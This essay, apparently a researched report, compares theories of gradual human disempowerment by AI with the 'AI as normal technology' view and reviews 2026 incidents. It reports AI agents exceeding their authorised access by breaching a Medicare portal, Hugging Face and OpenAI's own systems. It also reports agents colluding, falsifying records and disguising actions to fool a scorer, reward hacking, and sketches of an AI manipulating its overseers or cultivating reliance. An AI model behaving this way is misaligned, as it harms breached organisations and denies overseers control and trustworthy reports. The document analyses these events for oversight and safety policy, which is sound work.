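Kulveit and colleagues use coffee to explain why the economy seems to meet people's needs. People in rich countries can reliably buy coffee even though they have never met the people who grow and ship it. The growers and baristas work for pay, and customers can pay them because the customers have jobs too. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, and the share paid to workers has stayed near 60 percent for more than a century.

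If AI did most of the work, most of the pay would go to the AI's owners, and firms would have less reason to make what ordinary people want. People might still get richer. Suppose the economy grows by 10 percent a year and household spending by 3 percent. After twenty years, households spend 81 percent more, but their share of the economy has fallen from 70 percent to 19 percent. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities. The paper compares people in this position to cattle on an industrial farm, a harsher life than Butler imagined for his domesticated humans.

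Firms would have strong reasons to move in this direction. They can copy an AI system quickly, whereas a person takes years to train, and human labour is subject to taxes and safety rules that don't apply to software. The change could also reinforce itself. If young people expect AI to take over a profession, fewer of them will train for it, and employers will then depend on AI even more. American horse breeders similarly cut back in the 1920s, while horses still did most of the farm work.

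Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Drawing on the sociologist Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need gave rulers a reason to provide schools and extend political rights. They cite South Korea and Taiwan, where authoritarian governments invested in education and democracy followed about two generations later. Soldiers can also refuse orders, as French conscripts did in Algeria in 1961. Automated forces would remove that check, and AI surveillance could let a government stop a protest before it grew. Elections might continue, but citizens would have little leverage over a government that hardly needed their taxes, work or military service.

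"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that culture's dependence on people has limited how harmful it can become, because beliefs and customs that ruin their followers tend to disappear with them. AI systems can now write stories and arguments, choose who sees them, and learn from what other systems have written, so a harmful idea might one day spread without many human followers. The paper's example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, later models learned from those posts, and a few lines of prompting could bring out similar behaviour in another company's model, Llama 3.1. The example offers only limited support for the argument, because Sydney spread mostly through people's fascination with it.

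### Why obedient AI would not be enough

Kulveit and colleagues think that relying on one institution to correct another would only move the problem. If governments taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, citizens would come to depend on the state for their income just as the state stopped depending on them for taxes. Companies that profit from AI could also spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. And if a government took on the job of protecting people from AI propaganda, it would gain power over what they read.

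All this could happen even if AI systems do exactly what their operators want. A firm tells its AI to raise profits, a ministry tells another to cut costs, and a lonely man asks a third for company, though none of them asked for a society in which people hardly matter. The rivalry between owners that strengthened Butler's argument applies here too, so no owner can prevent that outcome by switching off his own system.

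Pensioners are an obvious counterexample to the idea that states look after people because they need their work. Most pensioners do little paid work, yet rich countries spend heavily on them, partly because they vote and partly because younger workers expect to grow old. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that these states still need the consent of working taxpayers, so states that need it less would be a better test.

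### Countries that live on oil

A rentier state is a country whose government lives largely on income from abroad, usually from oil, instead of taxing its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues see such countries as a preview of states that live on AI profits. A ruler with oil money can avoid taxing people, which makes them less interested in politics, and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal.

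The political scientist Michael Ross measured the effect in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001). He compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, using a democracy scale from 0 to 10. After allowing for income and several other differences, he estimated that a country as dependent on oil exports as Nigeria or Kuwait was in 1995 would score about 1.5 points lower because of its oil. Low taxes and high government spending appeared to explain part of this, as the theory predicts.

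Comparisons between countries can mislead, because a badly governed country may depend on oil as a result of failing to develop other industries. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore followed individual countries over long periods, and found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on natural resources.

Norway was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Today's democracies would also have courts, parties and elections in place before AI wealth arrived, so Norway may be a better guide to their future than Kuwait. But Norway still taxes its workers and needs them as soldiers and officials, and even the richest oil state needs people to run it. Oil states therefore can't show what would happen if a government didn't need its people at all. The effect of oil on democracy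 is modest and disputed, far short of the permanent disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

### AI at the pace of institutions

Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change because a better model does not by itself change how people work. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) described four stages of this change. Researchers improve the models, companies build products on them, early users learn to work with the products, and finally whole organisations and legal systems adapt. He thinks the last stage takes decades and has hardly begun, even in software.

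His precedent is the electrification of factories. Owners first replaced their steam engines with electric power and kept the old layout, which did not work well. It took them about forty years to learn that electricity let them put power wherever they wanted it, and to reorganise buildings, training and hiring around the assembly line.

The delay matters because AI's benefits and harms arise when people deploy it, as Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). Governments, firms and users therefore have many chances to intervene after a laboratory builds a system. Many limits on AI also lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. A cancer drug invented by AI would still need clinical trials, which can involve thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years.

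"AI as Normal Technology" also rejects the idea that a more intelligent machine is automatically more powerful. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), it splits intelligence into capability and power. For example, a program may be brilliant at finance but have no bank account. The paper argues that people have gained power through learning and tools, which is why we would seem superintelligent to someone from the ancient world, although our brains are much the same. On this view, AI is another such tool, so the important comparison is between AI alone and people who use AI.

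Chess seems to count against this, since engines eventually left their human partners with almost nothing to add. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that few real tasks reward sheer computation as chess does. They made two testable predictions, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

### Control without alignment

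Most of the controls that "AI as Normal Technology" recommends come from ordinary engineering. Auditors examine a system, and monitors watch it while it runs. Fail-safes put it into a safe state when something breaks, and circuit breakers halt it at a preset limit, as they halt trading on stock exchanges. Under the principle of least privilege, a system gets only the access its task requires, so a program that drafts invoices can't pay them. Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that software meets its specification.

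These controls can restrict a system whatever its goals are. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think people can control AI without first achieving alignment, which means giving it the right values. They wrote in 2025 that such control did not seem particularly hard. They also expect faults to appear early. If a robot sent to fetch paper clips as fast as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paper clips, its owner would have it redesigned long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

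That is convincing for faults that show up in small jobs, but less so for a system that behaves well until it has more to gain. The mamluks served al-Salih faithfully for years, but their loyalty to him was little evidence of how they would treat his heir. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both the claim that control without alignment is enough and the prediction of slow adoption. The group is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development within a few years.

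If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, much of people's future work will be controlling AI. In slides on *AI as Normal Technology* for a World Bank conference, Narayanan predicted that most human tasks would become specifying what AI should do and supervising it. He compares this to the work of a crane operator, who decides where the load goes but doesn't lift it himself. He estimates that coding and debugging are only about a third of the work in software. The rest is finding out what customers need, planning, and understanding the product well enough to take responsibility for it.

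### Does intelligence bring a wish to dominate?

Hinton expects any capable AI agent to seek more control to achieve its other goals. The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks people who fear this are confusing intelligence with ambition. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he describes intelligence as the ability to find ways to reach a goal, and argues that it does not determine what the goal is. He says intelligence and ambition go together in people because we evolved by competing with one another, whereas engineers design AI. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made the same case in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). LeCun has also said that the people who most want power are not usually the cleverest.

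The standard reply is that all this is true, but a machine can still have a reason to resist people without wanting to rule them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that fetches coffee. It doesn't care about staying alive, but it can't fetch the coffee if somebody switches it off, so avoiding shutdown helps with the task. Money, computing power and freedom to act help with most tasks. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence.

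In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) reviews the mathematical support for the idea. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most possible goals make it optimal for a machine to keep its options open, and shutdown removes them all. But the theorem concerns perfect optimisers, which real AI systems may not resemble. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow found that an agent with randomly chosen desires would lean toward protecting those desires and keeping its options open, but he put the odds that it would choose its own survival at no better than even. Clark concedes that the argument shows an incentive exists but not how strong it is.

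LeCun replies to Russell that engineers would build limits into the robot's objective, such as an instruction to stop when someone tells it to. This is sensible, but the question then becomes whether engineers can specify those limits well enough. Pinker and LeCun are right that intelligence alone brings no will to dominate, but developers give AI agents goals because an agent without one is useless.

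### A veto that nobody uses

Clark then supposes that a machine's goal is human welfare. It would not destroy people, because its goal requires them to do well, but it might still prefer never to be overruled. Suppose it serves a million people, ten of whom can override its decisions, and it could achieve 4 percent more of its goal by manipulating those ten so that they kept their formal authority but never used it. Even if the ten lost all their welfare, total welfare would fall by only 0.001 percent. In Clark's simplest case, the machine stops benefiting from manipulation only if the share of the population that holds the veto is at least as large as the share of the goal that the machine would recover, which here means 40,000 people.

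The result depends on strong assumptions. The machine must add up everyone's welfare, and manipulation must harm only the overseers. Most importantly, the machine must be certain that its goal is correct and that it is pursuing the goal competently. If it thinks it may be mistaken, people who can correct it are useful to it, so it may prefer to keep them alert. Researchers disagree about how often real systems would be this certain.

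People can also give up control through habit. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, gives the example of a driver who asks an AI for directions, finds them reliable and stops checking. A year later he can't find the way alone. Oberman writes ε for the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice, and assumes that it changes with each round:

ε(next) = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

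Here η measures how strongly the adviser's messages build reliance, and δ measures how quickly reliance fades. With η = 0.1 and δ = 0.02, someone who starts out independent follows the advice 39 percent of the time after five rounds, 60 percent after ten and eventually 83 percent. If the adviser turned hostile after ten rounds, a person who always chose correctly without advice could count on a correct choice only 40 percent of the time.

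An adviser that tries to win approval in every exchange may do better by first building up the person's reliance on it, if the relationship lasts long enough. In one of Oberman's examples, the best strategy builds reliance in sessions of sixteen rounds but not in sessions of fifteen. A safety test that used only short conversations would miss this behavior. A fixed cap on the adviser's influence limits how much control the person can lose, and frequent memory resets remove the reason to build reliance, but neither makes up for harm already done.

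In Oberman's model, a person either follows the advice or ignores its content. Real people also use advice to make their own plans. For example, a driver may infer from a suggested detour that there is traffic ahead. The model leaves this out, along with any change in what the person wants. It also measures the outcome a person can be sure of getting even with the worst possible adviser, so a large loss in the model does not mean that a well-meaning adviser would do any damage.

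Both papers describe people who still have the right to say no but can no longer use it in practice. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, a definition that covers such cases. Anyone in control must be able to choose and revise goals, must notice what is happening and respond, and must have enough capacity to deal with disturbances. The people and machines they rely on must also have sufficiently compatible goals.

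Under this definition, people can lose control without any machine gaining it. If faulty AI software froze every account at a town's only bank, the residents would lose control of their money, but nobody else would gain it. People could also lose control over small matters while keeping it over larger ones. The definition is so broad that a drought could count as a loss of control, and it doesn't measure how likely any loss is. But it explains why Kulveit and colleagues worry about obedient machines, since people who can stop every machine may still be unable to get what they want.

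### Where the accounts disagree

The two sides disagree even about how fast AI is spreading now. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that people count everyone who has access to a tool as a user. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. Most American doctors in one survey said they used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024.

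Narayanan said in an interview with Persuasion that the speed of AI adoption matters because ordinary policy tools need time to work. But slow adoption would not refute Kulveit and colleagues, who expect humans to lose control gradually. Over decades, people could build protections, but they could also get used to living without them.

The accounts also differ on whether people can usefully supervise work that is better than their own. Sometimes they can, because checking is easier than doing. A bank manager who could not plan a robbery can still see that the vault is empty. A legal strategy whose results will not appear for years is much harder to judge. Narayanan recognises the danger and avoids using AI as a black box or for tasks he has not first mastered. He spends about ten hours a week learning and trying out new ways of working. A firm that gave all its staff the same time would use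 a quarter of a forty-hour week, which its competitors might spend on other work.

Kulveit and colleagues think any firm that keeps people closely involved will be at a competitive disadvantage. Narayanan and Kapoor think the disadvantage will more often fall on firms that don't, because unsupervised AI makes expensive mistakes. Both can be right at different times, depending on how reliable the AI is. Suppose human review costs a firm $2 per task and catches every serious error, and the AI makes one such error in a thousand tasks, at a cost of $5,000 each. Without review, errors cost an average of $5 per task, so the firm that pays for review has lower costs. If the AI becomes ten times as reliable, errors cost only 50 cents per task, and the firm that skips review has lower costs.

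So the commercial case for supervision weakens as AI improves, even if the remaining errors include some terrible ones. It is also weaker from the start if others bear part of the damage. Laws can counter this by making firms pay for the harm they cause or by requiring review. Narayanan accepts that this will take hard political work. He said in Seoul that a future in which AI owned and ran companies would be "already dystopian", whether or not the AI was aligned. Kulveit and colleagues would agree, but they doubt that any country could sustain a ban on such companies if its rivals allowed them.

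### The record to October 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that 2027 would look pretty much like 2025. Much of the economic evidence still fits that prediction. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (May 2026) pointed to average economic growth and American unemployment below 5 percent. The number of radiologists has grown over the past decade, although Hinton had expected AI to replace them within five years.

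In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan added his own team's measurements of models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply in that time, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. One agent with 70 percent accuracy might succeed every time at the same 70 percent of tasks, so a firm could safely give it those tasks. Another might fail unpredictably at any task, which would make it far less useful, but the benchmarks his team examined would give both agents the same score. He also said that coding agents did not seem to be reducing engineers' workload, which fits his view that writing code was never the main obstacle.

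Their predictions about forecasting and persuasion are harder to score. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, objected that evolution had no reason to make humans as good at forecasting as possible. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that biology does not set the limit on human ability, because training, better data and tools, including AI, improve what people can do. That is reasonable, but it makes the prediction harder to refute, because better AI can also improve the performance of the people it is compared with.

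The largest uncertainty is whether AI will take over its own development. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in 2025 that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI systems learned to improve themselves. In July 2026 Narayanan said that the framework held unless such a break occurred, and that he was not very worried about one. He expected AI to get better at improvements that are easy to check, such as making a model faster, but not to match the creativity of human researchers soon. Nobody yet knows how to test that creativity well. His team was trying to measure it by giving agents a few thousand dollars and a research problem from a paper that was written but not yet public. The people who wrote it could then judge what the agents produced. He had no detailed findings yet, and he called his views on AI creativity hypotheses.

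Kulveit and colleagues' account is hard to refute because they gave no dates and ordinary statistics could miss the early stages of disempowerment, when people might still be prosperous and fully employed. They proposed better measures, such as AI's share of national income and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems.

Their claim about competition is easier to test. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it dropped that promise for cases where it lacks a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Kulveit and colleagues would have expected this, but perhaps not that leading developers would halt some of their work on safety grounds later that year.

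## AI agents that exceeded their instructions in 2026, and what their makers did

The developers halted that work after their AI agents broke into computer systems that nobody had told them to enter. An agent uses software tools to work through a task in many steps, without a person approving each one. Unlike the trading programs of 2010, which could only place and cancel orders, the agents of 2026 could plan, write programs, message one another and find security flaws that professional developers had missed. The year was therefore a first practical test of control over systems near human ability in some fields. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had recorded 44 cases of leading companies' agents escaping from tests, fabricating results or doing things their users did not want.

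### From the Medicare portal to the October restart

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models was researching public spending on medicine. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it tried a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal blocked some of its requests, but the agent got in and read non-public files containing aggregate statistics and file names. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor". Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) described it as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

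In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on isolating the models from the internet. The isolation failed, and between 11 and 13 July hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Agents also got into OpenAI's systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from a tool that monitored the company's security.

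Anthropic and Meta had the same problem as OpenAI. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during security tests it had set up wrongly, some as early as April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). Meta said its models had also hacked real systems during testing.

OpenAI responded by suspending research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for its results) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and evaluations continued. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September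 2026), and the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

On 20 September a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error. OpenAI paused again, this time stopping nearly all work in which its most capable models used tools, and later gave the model's escape as the reason. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, instead linked the pause to agents that had exceeded their instructions on American government websites over the summer, because OpenAI had disclosed those incidents hours before announcing the pause. In one case agents had taken freely available information from the SEC and posted it elsewhere on the internet.

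OpenAI also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The company resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October with internet access blocked, as it announced on 23 October. By then it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

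### What the agents were trying to do

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI studying the attack on Hugging Face. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), traced the attack to a misunderstanding about how OpenAI would mark a test.

Each agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a program by exploiting one particular flaw. The test's designers estimate that this is impossible for 30 to 40 percent of the programs. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answers anyway. But they had read the paper describing the test and concluded that an automatic scorer would check how they got each answer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this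 scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. One agent gave hundreds of assignments to others. Many of the agents that joined recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but thought it would help their peers.

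This was a serious failure of control, but the agents were trying to get passing scores, not to seize control. The one that had organised much of the cheating seems to have turned away from Hugging Face when the attack yielded nothing that would help with that. After Hugging Face revoked their access, some of the remaining agents decided to wait, and one told the others that a credential no longer worked. The agents did try to falsify records of their actions, but their written reasoning was about deceiving the scorer. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, wrote that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

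Their behaviour supports Hinton's expectation that any capable agent will seek more control, but gives much less support to his expectation that it will try to keep itself going. They sought more access because it was useful for their goal, much as Russell's coffee robot would avoid being switched off. But several volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances and sometimes ended their own runs, because the results would help the group.

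It is also a good example of what Wiener feared in 1960, a machine that pursues a badly chosen score by means its owner never considered. OpenAI's training may have made this worse. Axios reported that the company had sometimes rewarded models for succeeding by unintended methods. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program instead broke into the original, copied the answer and received the reward.

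The investigators didn't study how the agents came to behave this way, or whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. They also left out the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. In about 7 percent of the transcripts they studied, agents had disguised some actions as other actions. All the disguises the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out having missed better disguises.

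### How long the incidents went unnoticed

To control an AI system, people must notice a problem and be able and willing to stop the system. Control becomes harder as they depend on the system more. In 2026, people did worst at noticing problems, although they improved. The figures in brackets are days since the start of each incident.

| Incident | Began | Developer noticed | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
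| Medicare portal | 19 June | by 12 August (54) | 24 September (97) |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 July | 19 July (8) | 16 July (5) |
| Internet access during training | 20 September | 20 September (0) | by 25 September (5) |

The public learned of the second incident before OpenAI noticed it because Hugging Face, the victim, found it first. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and announced the intrusion three days later, without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI realized on 20 July that the agents were its own.

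OpenAI had missed several warnings. The company says that around 26 May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission, 55 days before it contained the July incident. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after agents overloaded an internal service, OpenAI discovered that they had also taken control of it. The company closed the routes the agents had used and restarted the tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way to communicate.

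Knight Capital made a similar mistake in 2011, when it fixed one trading error without asking what else could go wrong. OpenAI's staff knew that agents were sending messages, but the managers in charge of incident response did not realise what this meant. OpenAI had also focused its monitoring on internal use of its most advanced models and on their main training runs, so it did not cover every run in which a model used tools.

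Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used documents tabled in Australia's parliament to reconstruct the much longer delay over Medicare. OpenAI found the incident while reviewing billions of past runs, then took another 29 days to report it in an e-mail sent at 2:42 a.m. to the government agency's address for public tip-offs. Nobody there saw the e-mail for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after it arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about OpenAI's delay and wanted to know why the government's own systems had never detected the intrusion.

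Anthropic's earliest breach was at least three months old when the company disclosed it.

### Did the pauses work?

OpenAI was able to stop its models when it decided to. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case from before it disclosed the July attack. The company suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had not covered. It restored limited access after adding new tests and more monitoring.

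The attack on Hugging Face ended before OpenAI knew about it. Many of the agents, including the most important organisers, stopped running at the same moment on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably ended their runs unexpectedly. Hugging Face dealt with the remaining agents the next day.

OpenAI strengthened its systems during the August pause, but this did not prevent another escape in September, 23 days after the largest training run was cleared to start. During the second pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, reached the internet and communicated with each other across barriers meant to separate them. OpenAI repaired the flaws before it resumed training. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors, according to a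 statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

Outside researchers have confirmed only part of this. In a separate review, METR and Redwood estimated that only 75 to 94 percent of internal traffic from OpenAI's stronger agents was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. The estimate applies to the system as it stood on or before 21 July. OpenAI says it has since fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

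The new monitoring rules are much stricter than the old ones. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of alerting staff within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting something. If an alert suggests that an agent has crossed an important security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. An hour is much shorter than 55 days, but Knight's trading programs nearly ruined the firm in 45 minutes, and in July the first 53 agents to post on the main message board sent more than a thousand messages in three hours. OpenAI would still need an automatic stop, like the one on the futures exchange, for faults that do their damage before staff can respond.

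### Were the companies willing to stop?

Pauses and monitoring cost money. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the models being monitored. A company with a fixed supply of computers would therefore have about a sixth less computing power for the work itself than a rival with the same supply that skipped monitoring.

Anthropic had cited this kind of rivalry in February, when it weakened its promise to pause. Later that year, it still halted outside security tests and suspended its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). OpenAI also paused without waiting for its rivals to do the same. These decisions are evidence against the strongest version of the argument from competition, which holds that no company can be the first to stop.

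But the pauses were short. If the task horizons of AI models double every four months, a rival that kept training through OpenAI's 11-day pause would gain a lead of only about 6 percent in task horizon. After a six-month pause, the rival's horizon would be nearly three times as long as OpenAI's. Nobody has yet tested whether a leading company would pause that long while its rivals kept training.

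Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that companies should not have to act alone. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first, the only one it could take on its own. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Amodei and promised to match that commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026).

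The American government did not want to slow AI development. After meeting China's president in September, President Donald Trump agreed to share information about AI dangers, but he told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". His reason, quoted by Condon, was that America led China "by a lot" and intended to keep its lead. The companies had made the same argument about their own rivals.

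On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps...* (September 2026) reports that Trump called the accord morally binding, but that it is voluntary and has no legal force. An outside auditor could help detect problems, since OpenAI's own staff had seen the signs and misjudged them, but the accord does much less to make a company stop when stopping would be expensive.

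### How much the laboratories depend on AI

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its software, up from low single digits before February 2025, according to the company's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). In its R&D Automation Index, Anthropic also estimates that the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads under human supervision rose from less than 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August.

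Anthropic produced both figures, used its own models to make the ratings for the index, and has a commercial interest in showing how capable those models are. The share of code Claude writes also overstates its share of the work. If coding and debugging are about a third of the work in software, as Narayanan estimates, writing 80 percent of the code amounts to roughly a quarter of the job.

A better measure of dependence is how much a company can do without the system. OpenAI barred its most capable models from nearly all tool use for 11 days, and the company survived. A hospital or an electricity grid that relied on them to the same extent could not have done this safely. Such pauses will also halt more of a laboratory's work as AI takes over more of the research.

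People already depend on AI to find out what AI has done. The transcripts of the July attack were so long that Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of them, using about $400,000 worth of computing in six days. They wrote that without AI, an investigation like this would have been completely infeasible in the time they had. But Sol was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and the investigators caught it making errors and uncritically adopting the point of view of the agents in the transcripts. They noticed no lies, but were not confident they would have noticed any.

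OpenAI expects its models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. This may be the only way to supervise thousands of agents that work faster than people can read. It is then very important that the monitors be independent of the agents they supervise, but the July agents had cooperated with other agents they were never supposed to have contact with.

### Two readings of the record

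On the hopeful reading, institutions learned quickly. The damage was limited, and people halted the systems. OpenAI took weeks to notice one incident but caught a later one on the day it happened. It also rewrote its rules and withheld a model it had planned to sell. Australia's government set up a taskforce and now has a stronger case for the AI safety law it may introduce in 2027. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that faults would appear in small jobs, early enough for people to correct them, and most of these faults appeared in tests.

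A more pessimistic interpretation is that people were lucky the agents' activity was visible. More than a thousand agents posted messages where staff could read them, and agent activity had overloaded an internal service days before the attack. OpenAI still did not connect its agents with the attack until four days after the victim had announced it. OpenAI's restraint was also voluntary, and the pressure from rivals that had led Anthropic to weaken its promise remained.

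The hopeful reading is right that people could still shut these systems down, and the systems did not prevent them from doing so. The faster detection is less reassuring, because the agents were mostly trying to fool a scorer that did not exist. An agent trying to fool its supervisors would have drawn less attention to itself, and faster alerts don't help if nothing triggers them. OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again, and under the voluntary accord it will decide for itself when a problem is serious enough.
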